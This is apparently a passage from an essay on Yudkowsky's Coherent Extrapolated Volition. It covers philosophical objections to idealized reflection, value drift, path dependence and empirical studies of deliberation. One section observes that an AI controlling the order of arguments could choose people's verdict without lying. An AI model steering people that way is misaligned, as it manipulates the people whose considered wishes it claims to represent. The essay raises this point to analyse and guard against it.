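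In principle, the AI estimates what opinions each person would hold if they gained new knowledge, thought for a year, and grew up for another fifty. It then looks for *coherence*, meaning strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes without strong opposition. The answer can be statistical, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something.

Coherence gives more weight to strong and clear wishes, so it can differ from a majority vote. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but suppose we multiply the percentage of people by the strength of their wish and by its clarity. If the majority's wish has strength 1 and clarity 0.5, and the minority's has strength 5 and clarity 1, the majority scores 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30 and the minority scores 10 × 5 × 1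 = 50.

The AI is supposed to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, without trying to create agreement where they differ. In an example from Arbital, those wishes agree that nobody should turn people into paperclips but differ on pizza toppings, so the AI should stop anyone from doing the former without interfering in the choice of toppings.

### Distance, spread and muddle

An AI can predict some extrapolated wishes much better than others. Yudkowsky used three rough measures for this, which he expected to replace with something more elegant.

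*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it are. Fred's actual decision to take box A is "ground zero".

| Distance | How the present person would respond | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short | They would readily agree once someone explained it | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | They would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious | Fred doesn't want to kill Steve |
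| Long | They would find it blankly incomprehensible | Our remote future selves place enormous value on cheesecake |

A judge's horror at a future doesn't tell them how distant the wish behind it is. A wish can infuriate someone who understands it perfectly well, and they may even come to share it after some argument. To gauge the distance, the judge could ask the AI to explain the wish and see how much of the explanation they can follow.

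*Spread* is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out today. Becoming a better person can reduce or increase spread. Someone torn between moving to Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become may have thousands of other choices that depend on that decision.

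*Muddle* is how much a wish contradicts itself. Your wish is muddled if you would reject a banana when given one but complain indignantly if you weren't given one. Fred's wish would also be muddled if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B and was then outraged to find box A empty.

When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

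He sets a much tighter limit for humans. In everyday life, we shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because we do it badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept his answer. By this standard, a politician who promises that people will eventually love the humanoids deserves no trust while those people are protesting. An AI might be entitled to extrapolate further, but only if its predictions are more reliable than the politician's.

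### Why "no" counts for more than "yes"

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be conservative about saying "yes" and to listen carefully for "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this justifies encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, though it probably does justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

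Ruling out one future leaves far more room to correct a mistake than choosing one. If there are 1,000 possible futures, ruling one out leaves 999 open, while choosing one leaves only that one. An AI should therefore need much better evidence about what people would want after idealized reflection before it chooses a future for them than before it rules one out.

A refusal loses its advantage if it is broad, because someone who says "no" to every future that differs from the present has in effect chosen the present. Yudkowsky accordingly says that avoiding a narrow slice of the future takes less agreement than steering humanity into one. This leaves open how sure a Last Judge must be before using a veto.

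Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky decided that he had been treating CEV both as a pleasant world to live in and as the first step in asking people what world they want, and that these needed different designs. The rules about agreement and influence now belonged mainly to the pleasant world. He argued that if the first step required broad agreement for every large change, people might never agree enough to replace the programmers' rules with better ones. The rules could still appear in the first step if they didn't cause this problem. He left the earlier version in to show that he was still working things out, and said he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

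He also accepted that humanity might one day hand the world over to a wish it couldn't understand, but he said "I would want there to be a comprehensible reason", because otherwise he would find it hard to remember why he cared. He suggested using people's medium-distance wishes to decide whether to rely on their long-distance ones. Today's people could then understand why they should trust the selves who make that decision, even if they couldn't understand where it led.

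A Last Judge can use this to question an AI that defends a baffling future. An AI that says "You would love it if you were wiser" should also explain what would make the person wiser and why people today have reason to trust that wiser person's verdict. Yudkowsky guesses that an AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning. If he is right, the judge might have to find the reason for trust in the AI's design instead.

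### The two cases

Knowing more would affect the judge's objection to the hidden textbooks first. The judge would find out whether secrecy makes people learn more science and whether anyone dies because a neighbor has kept a cure secret. With more thought, the judge might find a milder arrangement, such as sealed books that anyone may open, and then decide that discovery is worth protecting but compulsory secrecy is unnecessary.

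The clause about the people we wish we were could support either side. Some people look up every answer and wish they had more patience, so their idealized versions might welcome the secrecy. Others wish they were more generous with what they know, so their idealized versions might oppose it. A judge might also discover that they love open science partly because they enjoy knowing more than other people. If all these people had grown up together, they would have argued at length with the parents of sick children and with people who spent years looking for a law of nature and never found it.

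Puzzle lovers and parents might still disagree no matter how long they reflected. An AI that found such a disagreement should leave both ways of life open.

Knowing more matters here because Underhill's neighbors sign up for the humanoids before they know about the prohibitions or Sledge's operation. They feel little horror at first, but CEV is meant to detect horror they would feel later. In Yudkowsky's words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

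With more time to think, people would notice that a humanoid could stand by with bandages while Underhill mends his own door. Their ideals would probably support some of the protection. A smoker who wishes they could quit might welcome a robot that hides the cigarettes, but few people wish to be forbidden to use a hammer. When the AI predicts how people would grow up together, it also has to leave out the humanoids' surgery, because people who have had it can no longer object.

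| Result of reflection | Hidden textbooks | Protective robots |
|---|---|---|
| The discomfort dissolves | People who know what secrecy costs still choose it, for reasons the judge can follow | People who know every prohibition still choose the humanoids, without surgery or pressure |
| The mistake is confirmed | People object more strongly once they learn who suffers from the secrecy | People want their tools back, and the operation horrifies them more as they learn about it |
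| There is no answer | People remain divided, or would regret either choice | People remain divided over how much liberty to give up for safety |

The humanoids probably belong in the second row, because the objection to them needs only a short-distance extrapolation, and Underhill already has that objection by the end of the story. The textbooks are harder to place. Even if the judge stopped feeling horrified, that would show only that secrecy is acceptable. Imposing it on everyone is a very specific "yes" that would need wide agreement.

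### How CEV looks in 2026

CEV was not meant for the first powerful AI. Arbital recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks and keeping CEV as something people could agree to attempt later, once they are out of immediate danger. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try to implement it at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

In *Positive Alignment* (May 2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues treat CEV as a precursor to their own proposal. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, starting with the systems people use now. They expect many people and institutions to pursue different goals, which will keep changing, and they don't assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

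Laukkonen and colleagues keep part of the idea behind "the people we wished we were". A person could authorize an AI to help bring their immediate actions into line with their higher goals. Because the person chooses those goals and consents to the help, the AI doesn't have to predict what an idealized version of them would want. Someone else could choose an AI that simply follows instructions.

They start by doubting that there is an endpoint and don't try to prove that none exists. They cite international research that finds some common patterns in flourishing, such as the importance of social connection, along with trade-offs that depend on context. We would expect this if people's reflective wishes agreed on some things and not others, though surveys of people as they are now can't establish what they would want after ideal reflection.

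If there is no common endpoint, a judge can't settle the case of the hidden textbooks by asking what humanity would finally decide. The judge could instead ask whether people who love secrecy and people who love libraries can each live as they choose. This test would count heavily against the humanoids, who impose one idea of a good life on everyone. It doesn't fully settle the case of the textbooks, because if one town publishes the laws of physics, the next town will find it hard to keep them hidden, and somebody has to decide which town gives way.

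## When idealized reflection gives no verdict or the wrong one

A judge could at least understand a result that left the two towns divided. Philosophers also argue that idealized reflection can fail in less obvious ways, either because nobody could carry it out or because its verdict depends on choices the procedure doesn't settle.

### Comparing lives from one standpoint

To work out which of two worlds a person would prefer with full information, an AI has to model someone who knows what it is like to live in both. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel argued that this is unworkable.

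She might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But if she grows up with open textbooks and then moves to the hidden-textbook world, she already knows why the stars shine, so she can't find out what it is like to discover it. Or she could live each life with no memory of the others and recover all her memories at the end. She would then remember loving the library and loving the secrecy, judging each by the values she held at the time. She would have all the facts, but she couldn't work out from them how to combine the two verdicts.

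Connie Rosati made a similar objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), arguing that how a life strikes someone depends on what kind of person they are. A shy person and a sociable one would learn different things from a year in the same crowded house, and nobody can be both at once.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that surveys the replies, points out that Sobel's argument needs an informed person who never makes a mistake. No way of making moral decisions meets that standard, so the argument rules out far too much. In a 2006 thesis, Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives two at a time and accepting an accurate but imprecise ranking, as people do with flavors of ice cream. Anton Tupa argued in another thesis that an adviser can assess a life from facts about it, without taking on the viewpoint of the person living it.

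A commenter on Gwern's post argued that we can surely tell that a day spent reading a good book is better than a day spent being beaten up by angry baboons. Gwern answered that solving one easy case doesn't solve the general problem. That is true, but a Last Judge only has to assess one proposal, not rank every possible life.

Sledge's operation is similar to the baboon case, since we can see what is wrong with it without having lived as a surgical patient of the humanoids. The hidden textbooks are a harder case. Another commenter suggested that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable. A good account of well-being might leave some lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness leaves some heads undecided. In that case, the lack of a ranking is no reason to refuse the textbook world.

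### An adviser as strange as the future

Anyone who could take in all this information would be very unlike us. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. His ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe says it is kind of like happiness, and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

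Carlsmith could create this world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see the appeal of the puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake and can't explain why in terms he could follow. A judge who consults a wiser self about a future they can't understand is no better able to tell insight from error if they can't understand the wiser self either.

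The idealized adviser might not wish us well. Sobel suggests that a vastly superior version of a person might find the ordinary version pathetic enough to wish him dead. Gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, and we have no particular reason to expect contempt. But we can't assume kindness either, unless the procedure for creating the adviser ensures it.

In "Facts and Values" (1986), Railton gave a condition that might help. Whatever is good for a person must be something they would find compelling or attractive to some degree, at least if they were rational and aware. He thought it would be "intolerably alienated" to suppose that someone's good might not appeal to them at all. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* finds the same intuition behind desire-based theories of well-being, which hold that the ends we use to judge a life must not be completely foreign to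 the person living it.

Galaxy Joe passes Railton's test as it stands, because he is rational and aware and finds the mirrors very compelling. The test needs a condition about the Carlsmith who exists now.

Rosati supplied this in "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996). As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her earlier paper, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Her later paper turns this into two conditions:

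1. The person would care about the thing for their actual self if they were in the idealized conditions.
2. The person, as they are now, would care about what they would want in those conditions.

The second condition applies when the actual person is awake, sober and calm, and isn't overlooking anything they could easily find out. If Carlsmith thinks it over calmly and still doesn't care what a galaxy-sized descendant of his mind would want, the descendant's love of mirrors doesn't make the mirrors good for him.

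Rosati also objected that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, even though their ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that we can count a person's ideals among their motives. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were has much the same effect. A person who hates Steve and hopes to outgrow the hatred already cares what a less hateful self would want.

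Rosati's second condition concerns people as they are, so the judge can test it by describing the adviser and asking whether people today would want to listen to someone like that. Yudkowsky's demand for a comprehensible reason is also meant to give the judge a question they can answer.

People may accept only advisers who agree with them. An American in 1958 might have gladly followed a better-informed self on every subject except marriage. It helps to choose advisers before hearing their advice, because rejecting one kind of adviser only after an unwelcome answer looks like prejudice.

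### Why idealize at all

A skeptic may ask why the judge should consult an improved self rather than the actual one. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch uses a watch as an analogy for our reactions. We make sure a watch has a good battery because we want it to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to care about the battery.

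Someone who believes that moral truth is independent of us has an obvious reason to want informed, unbiased judges, since they are more likely to find it. But many people who appeal to idealized reflection think that our reactions *make* things valuable. Enoch objects that they can't justify improving those reactions by saying that the improved ones are more accurate.

A good reply starts from what a desire is about. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. She wants the marriage she imagines. Correcting her picture of it shows whether she wants the real one, and we can say this without supposing that her desires track some independent truth. Similarly, someone who has never tasted pineapple could turn out to love it.

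This reply justifies giving people accurate information about their options, but it doesn't obviously justify making them kinder or more consistent. Dale Dorsey has argued that both critics and defenders of idealization overlook the very different roles it can play. The difference matters a lot for a judge. An AI that predicts people will accept a future once they know what happens in it is correcting their picture of the future. But if it predicts they will accept it once they have better characters, it is changing the people and has to explain why the new characters are better.

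### Which idealization to use

Carlsmith doubts that full information can settle the rules of reflection independently of what the person currently thinks. If our present knowledge of the world can't tell us what to want for its own sake, he points out, there is little reason to think that perfect knowledge could. Someone who knew every fact about safety and liberty would still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and how far to trust their intuitions when these conflict with a simple theory.

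Even taking in information can raise the problem. Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or mistakes in logic. People who have read it say it opened their eyes, while people who haven't call it brainwashing. An AI modeling an altruist's reflection has to decide whether the altruist reads the book.

A person's own present attitudes may not be able to set the rules for reflection, because people have conflicting attitudes about how to reflect, just as they do about other things. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most of us side with the wish, but both are desires, and it takes some further argument to show why the desire about a desire should win. If people's present attitudes about reflection can never be wrong, those attitudes also can't correct a bad method, so someone who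 prefers never to hear from critics would be justified in avoiding them.

Choosing a method of reflection by asking which one people would choose after ideal reflection is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. It also isn't enough that people endorse a method after going through it, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips may well look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment.

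Adding more checks doesn't end the problem. Suppose ten copies of you think for a thousand years, and ten more spend another thousand years reviewing every step. We could still ask for a hundred copies, a million years, or reviewers of the reviewers. Carlsmith says this feels like a game of naming the largest number.

Carlsmith sensibly answers his own worries by accepting some vagueness. He can't say exactly which idealized self has authority over him, but none of the plausible ones wants to devote everything to eating bricks or torturing cats. If they all reject something, he has good reason to think it would be a mistake. Beyond that, he thinks people have to choose. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could just refuse to follow such a self.

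A Last Judge can use the point about bricks and cats, but because they are deciding for everyone, they have much less right to settle the remaining questions by personal choice.

### Reasonable steps to a terrible place

A person might agree to each step of their reflection and still hate where it ends. Armstrong, whose siren worlds show the danger of a search for attractive futures, describes this possibility in *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*. He begins as Armstrong 1, who would like to be more altruistic, and each version then decides what the next will value:

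| Version | What he does |
|---|---|
| Armstrong 1 | Wants to value other people more |
| Armstrong 2 | Makes himself perfectly altruistic toward humans, and cares more about animals |
| Armstrong 3 | Sees no reason to favor humans, and values all sentient creatures equally |
| Armstrong 4 | Finds sentience hard to define, and extends his concern to all living things |
| Armstrong 5 | Finds life hard to define too, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty |
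| Armstrong 6 | Decides that anything can be beautiful to someone, and values everything |
| Armstrong 7 | Is upset that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, and tries to destroy all life so that the remaining objects can be left in peace |

Armstrong wants his initial values to win if there is a large conflict between them and Armstrong 7's. Someone might object that Armstrong 7's values are the ones he would reach by following a path he wanted to follow. Armstrong replies that now he knows where the path leads, he had better change it. He isn't sure whether to give up on becoming more altruistic, altering his own motives or learning more, but he thinks he must give up at least one of them. He doesn't claim that this drift in values is inevitable.

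Some readers thought the later Armstrongs were just reasoning badly. Deciding to value all worthwhile things is circular, and a version who really was cleverer would notice. The lack of a sharp boundary between living and non-living things also doesn't imply that a rock matters as much as a person. If the AI caught these mistakes, this particular chain would break.

But we can't count on every bad chain containing an obvious blunder. In one comment, a man shows the sequence to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks him which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. He says he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him smarter. The AI then asks which ways of doing that are safe.

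An AI could refuse to take the first step unless the person would accept the final result today. That would stop Armstrong 7, but one commenter observed that it would also keep a committed racist from ever changing. Another commenter imagined an 18th-century white man who refuses to give black people rights because the same reasoning would give rights to women next. He correctly predicts where the reasoning leads, but he is wrong to be horrified by it. The first commenter suggested a compromise that allows only two or three steps away from the present person. This limits the damage from a bad chain of steps, but three steps might not be enough to end slavery, and people could disagree about what counts as one step.

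Reflective equilibrium may be safer than a process in which higher ideals always overrule ordinary desires. In Armstrong's chain, the ideal of altruism keeps expanding and overrides everything else. If he could also revise the ideal when it conflicted with his love of living things, he would probably stop well before Armstrong 7. His love of living things would have to stand up to criticism too, so he would not simply be rejecting an unwelcome conclusion.

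When a conclusion seems monstrous, the judge has reason to check the steps again, but the reaction doesn't prove that one of them was wrong. If it did, the 18th-century man would be right.

### When the order of arguments decides

The result of reflection is *path-dependent* if it depends on the order in which people encounter arguments and experiences. A commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that there is any neutral way to "know more", since an AI must decide what to tell people and when. Someone might care more about others after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, or less after a hundred stories about people treating each other badly.

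It isn't obvious that the order would still matter once someone had heard everything. A small example shows how it could. Suppose a judge's support for hiding the textbooks can range from 0 to 100 and starts at 50. They will hear two arguments:

- **Discovery means more to people who make it themselves.** This raises support by 20 points, unless support is already below 40, in which case the judge dismisses it as romantic nonsense.
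- **Slow learners will die without knowing why the stars shine.** This lowers support by 20 points, unless support is already above 60, in which case the judge accepts it as the price of something wonderful.

| What the judge hears first | Support after one argument | Support after both |
|---|---|---|
| The argument about discovery | 70 | 70 |
| The argument about slow learners | 30 | 30 |

Both versions of the judge have heard the same arguments, and neither has made a factual mistake. Hearing the arguments again moves their support further apart, to 90 and 10. If each argument had the same effect whatever the judge already believed, support would return to 50 in either order. The order matters because the first argument changes how seriously the judge takes the second.

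An AI that controls the order can therefore choose the verdict without lying. The judge should ask it to model reflection in many orders. There are 3,628,800 ways to order ten arguments, so the AI might have to use a random sample. Averaging the results wouldn't help much. In the example, the average is 50, which describes neither version of the judge and doesn't help decide whether to hide the textbooks.

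If people reach the same verdict whatever order they hear the arguments in, the order didn't cause it. Suppose support for operating on people who object starts at 10, and the arguments for and against work as they do above. The judge dismisses the argument in favor whenever they hear it, so support never rises above 10. But, as with Brandt's procedure, an ingrained prejudice would be equally stable, because the judge would dismiss every argument against it.

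### Why different people may not agree

CEV relies on agreement between people as well as within each person. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that we shouldn't expect people to agree on what makes a future close to the best possible, however well they reflect.

Most people today value health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree on them while ultimately wanting very different things. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, but their agreement with other Americans may owe more to that pressure than to moral reflection.

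Nobody has yet reflected for very long. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people to walkers who set out from the same spot. If two walkers' directions differ by five degrees, they are less than a meter apart after ten meters, but almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. Advanced AI could let people reflect for the equivalent of millions of years, with different AI advisers and perhaps redesigned minds, which would give small initial differences far more time to grow.

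The rest of the argument depends on whether there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Moral *antirealists* deny that there are, so they can't expect people to reach the same moral views by discovering such truths. Suppose two antirealists both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently, and there are countless possibilities that no human has experienced. If there were ten such questions, and the two had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all ten only 35% of the time.

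Moral realists, who believe in independent moral truths, have more reason to hope that very different minds would move toward the same conclusion. The arguments for the correct view may be stronger than those for its rivals, or anyone who has a valuable experience may be able to tell that it is valuable. Realists can add that many apparent moral disputes are about facts. For example, two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia may only disagree about what its effects would be.

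MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that agreement is more likely if realism is true. But they expect the correct view to seem weird or even alien. People might learn it without wanting to act on it, and if learning it would change what they want, they might prefer not to learn it. Few people would stop buying their partner birthday presents because a much wiser version of themselves could no longer justify favoring that partner over a stranger.

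They also find it hard to see why humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs. If something in the world leads minds to agree, it should affect other minds too, and if nothing does, shared human nature seems too weak to settle so many precise questions. They recommend acting mostly as if broad agreement is possible, partly because people can achieve more if it is. That may be a good reason to work toward agreement, but it doesn't make agreement more likely, so a judge shouldn't count it as evidence that a proposed future has everyone's reflective support.

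Their case is strongest against the idea that people would agree on a nearly perfect future. A Last Judge only has to decide whether one future is acceptable, which is much easier. People who can't agree on a voting system may still all reject one under which everyone loses horribly. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognizably human with people who want it to be radically different. The two groups disagree deeply about what should come after advanced AI, but both want to prevent obvious catastrophes.

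People who disagree can also make deals. If some want a common-sense utopia and others want as much happiness as possible, the first group could have the Milky Way and the second could have the other galaxies. Each would get nearly everything it wants. This wouldn't work for two groups that both want all the same resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about threats, because someone who doesn't care about animals could extort something from someone who does by threatening to mistreat the animals.

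People also disagree about some of the outcomes to avoid. Nearly everyone would reject the torture of innocent people, but only some would call a small, happy population a catastrophe. The more a veto depends on a disputed theory of value, the weaker the judge's claim that humanity's reflection supports it.

### Limits that reflection may not cross

If reflection can go wrong, it may be safer to forbid some things whatever conclusion people reach by reflecting. Kazeev and Phan (2026) take this approach to training AI in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They want an AI to solve people's problems competently, but without giving up accuracy, honesty or lawfulness for a better result. If it can't help without violating one of these, it should refuse.

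Under Kazeev and Phan's rules, the AI maximizes competence over a permitted set of actions. A lie is outside that set, however much good it would do. For example, overstating how well a treatment will go can make patients more likely to stick to it. If CEV found that idealized humanity approved of such lies, an AI that followed CEV would tell them, but one that followed Kazeev and Phan's rules would not.

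They defend these limits by arguing that almost any goal requires them. For example, nobody can extrapolate humanity's wishes from false beliefs, so CEV already depends on accuracy. They admit that honesty and lawfulness are less certain to survive extrapolation, so they want to fix those two in advance. One objection is that the list reflects a particular Western tradition. They reply that we can check accuracy against reality and honesty against what the AI believes, without asking what a population prefers. This makes the limits testable, but it doesn't settle whether they should override everyone's considered wishes. People who would rather have a comforting lie from their doctor could reasonably object.

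The judge can use the limits to settle part of the robot case quickly. The humanoids' story about Sledge's brain tumor is a lie, so they fail even if everything else they did somehow passed reflection. Kazeev and Phan treat withholding information more leniently than asserting something false, provided that the AI is as open about the withholding as the law allows. An AI might therefore pass if it kept a textbook locked and said so, but it would fail if it claimed that nobody knows why the stars shine.

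But the list leaves out liberty. If the humanoids stopped lying, obeyed the law and explained every prohibition before anyone signed a contract, they could meet all the requirements and still take away every hammer in town. Kazeev and Phan's limits are for AI systems that give advice and complete tasks, so a judge who used them to assess a whole future would need to add other limits and defend each one.

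### What reflection can still decide

Idealized reflection is most useful to a judge when the verdict needs little idealization. People should be able to reach it by learning facts they already care about, without their character having to change first. The verdict should also stay the same when the AI reorders the arguments or uses another reasonable method, and people who start with different values should share it. The judge must still check that people considered the opposing arguments fairly.

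| Question | Can reflection decide it? |
|---|---|
| May the humanoids operate on people who object? | Very probably. People with very different values would reject it once they knew what the operation does. |
| May someone hide a cure from the parents of a sick child? | Very probably. Even most people who love discovery would make an exception for this. |
| Must everyone give up dangerous tools to be safer? | In part. Reflection can rule out banning every hammer if bandages would do, but people may never agree on the exact balance. |
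| Should everyone have to discover physics for themselves? | Probably not. The answer may depend on the order of the arguments and on how much each person values discovery. |
| Should galaxy Joe's mirrors replace the puppies? | Not for a judge today, who can neither understand the reasons nor tell whether to trust the adviser. |

The judge can therefore assess the parts of a proposed future separately, even though they must accept or refuse it as a whole. If almost everyone would reject one part on learning the facts, the judge has a reason to refuse the whole, even if the rest remains unclear. If the only doubts concern questions like compulsory discovery, an AI that reports a confident verdict from humanity's idealized wishes should be able to tell the judge which methods and orders it tried, and how many people ended up disagreeing with that verdict.

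## What happens when people and machines actually reflect

Researchers can't observe idealized reflection, because no one has all the facts or a thousand years to think. They have instead watched ordinary people deliberate for a few days, tracked public opinion for decades, and had AI models play citizens who argue with one another.

### A long weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll*, which tries out two clauses of CEV on a tiny scale, because participants learn more and talk it over with others. The organizers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree. The participants aren't asked to reach a consensus, and afterward they each answer the same survey again in private.

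The best-known example is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a weekend of deliberation in September 2019. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10, as did 844 people who stayed at home. Republicans and Democrats were strongly opposed on 26 of the proposals. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of those 26 after the weekend, while the people at home had hardly changed.

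Some of the changes were very large. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. But the parties moved closer without necessarily agreeing, and on the 21 less polarized proposals they moved significantly closer in only five cases. Fishkin and colleagues think partisans had formed their views without seriously considering the other side's arguments. If so, reflection should bring people together mainly when they haven't considered each other's arguments, and less when they have and still want different things.

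An AI also couldn't predict the result just by averaging people's opinions. Suppose three people at 2, 5 and 9 on the scale each move halfway to the group's average. They end up at about 3.7, 5.2 and 7.2, still in the same order, and repeating the step brings them closer to agreement. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studies how opinions mix during deliberation, using a statistic that compares rankings, and finds that many mathematical models of opinion change fail to explain the mixing.

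The changes in Dallas mostly didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) gave each participant a single score, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), based on their answers on the 26 polarized proposals, and surveyed the participants again ten months later (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*).

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
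| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About a third of the overall change remained, and even that seems to disappear when participants are compared with the people who stayed at home. The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on how people voted. A year later, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. The participants had been slightly more liberal and better educated from the start, but a statistical model that accounted for such differences still underestimated their support for Biden.

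It isn't obvious which column shows what people think on reflection. Fishkin and colleagues favor the middle one, because people later forget what they learned and go back to their usual friends and news. That seems right by the standard of CEV, since people who have forgotten the facts know less. But the friendly company in the hotel may also have influenced people, and four days is too short to tell.

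The proposals in Dallas were also familiar, and politicians were already debating them. The poll shows that reflection can change people's views a lot on questions like these, but it doesn't show whether reflection would overcome their horror at a world without textbooks.

### Which opinions gain ground over decades

In 2015, Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed that an opinion tends to spread if people can argue that it is fair or prevents harm, because nearly everyone cares about both. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity, they say, persuade conservatives but have little effect on liberals. Strimling and three colleagues tested the theory in 2019, and it fits more than 40 years of opinion data on 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*.

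Suppose liberals and conservatives both start out evenly divided over gay marriage. Whenever someone hears an argument for the other side, they have a 10% chance of switching. The exception is that liberals have only a 5% chance of being persuaded by arguments against gay marriage, which rest on purity and authority. Liberals therefore drift toward acceptance. Conservatives are equally open to both sides, but they now hear more arguments for acceptance, so they follow.

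A position's *argument advantage* is the theory's measure of how much better it does than the opposing position on the widely accepted kinds of argument. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) used this measure to forecast Americans' views on 63 moral questions in 2018 from data up to 2010. The typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for a forecast that extended past trends and 6.7 for one that assumed no change. However, the researchers made the forecast in hindsight, using argument advantages they measured years after 2010.

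The pattern is weaker worldwide but still clear. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) compared argument advantage with changes in opinion on 33 issues, using surveys from 94 societies, and found a correlation of 0.63. Its measure of argument advantage came from asking 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments supported which side, so the result depends on the assumption that people elsewhere would answer similarly. The theory was clearly wrong about one issue. Fairness favors giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this has fallen.

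If the theory is right, a judge's horror is more likely to be parochial when they can explain it only by appealing to purity or authority. The humanoids are a less clear case, because the robots prevent harm while their opponents defend liberty, which the later studies count among the widely accepted kinds of argument. Opinion tends to change slowly when both sides have such arguments. In the hidden-textbook world, people who want open books can appeal to harm, fairness and liberty, while the joy of discovery isn't on the theory's list, so we would expect opinion to drift toward opening the books.

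That prediction holds only if people are allowed to argue about the secrecy. Strimling told Nautilus that an opinion can gain ground only if people are discussing the question. If a ban on public talk about science also covers the ban itself, secrecy could remain popular for centuries without having survived criticism.

The larger problem is that an opinion can become more popular without being right. The global surveys show growing acceptance of keeping found money, though neither side of that issue had an argument advantage. Someone who thinks purity matters will see the whole trend as a decline, as Carlyle would have. The theory describes how opinion is likely to change, but a judge still has to decide whether that change would be an improvement.

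### Asking people which values are wiser

Two projects from 2024 tried to collect people's reflective judgments more directly. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed a *moral graph* in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). People describe a value they would want an AI to act on in a particular situation. Others then judge which of two such values is wiser there, and each link in the graph records one of these collective judgments. The researchers tried this with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including how an AI should advise someone considering an abortion, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair.

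This is closer to CEV than an ordinary poll is, because people can say that somebody else's value is wiser than the one they started with. A judge could use it to ask whether people who love open science would come to see the value of discovery as wiser. But people can compare only the values that somebody has described. A graph made by Americans in 1958 might have shown racial separation as wiser than integration.

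Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the Habermas Machine, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a group write down their opinions, the AI drafts a statement they might all endorse, and it revises the draft using their criticisms. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and often moved toward a shared view.

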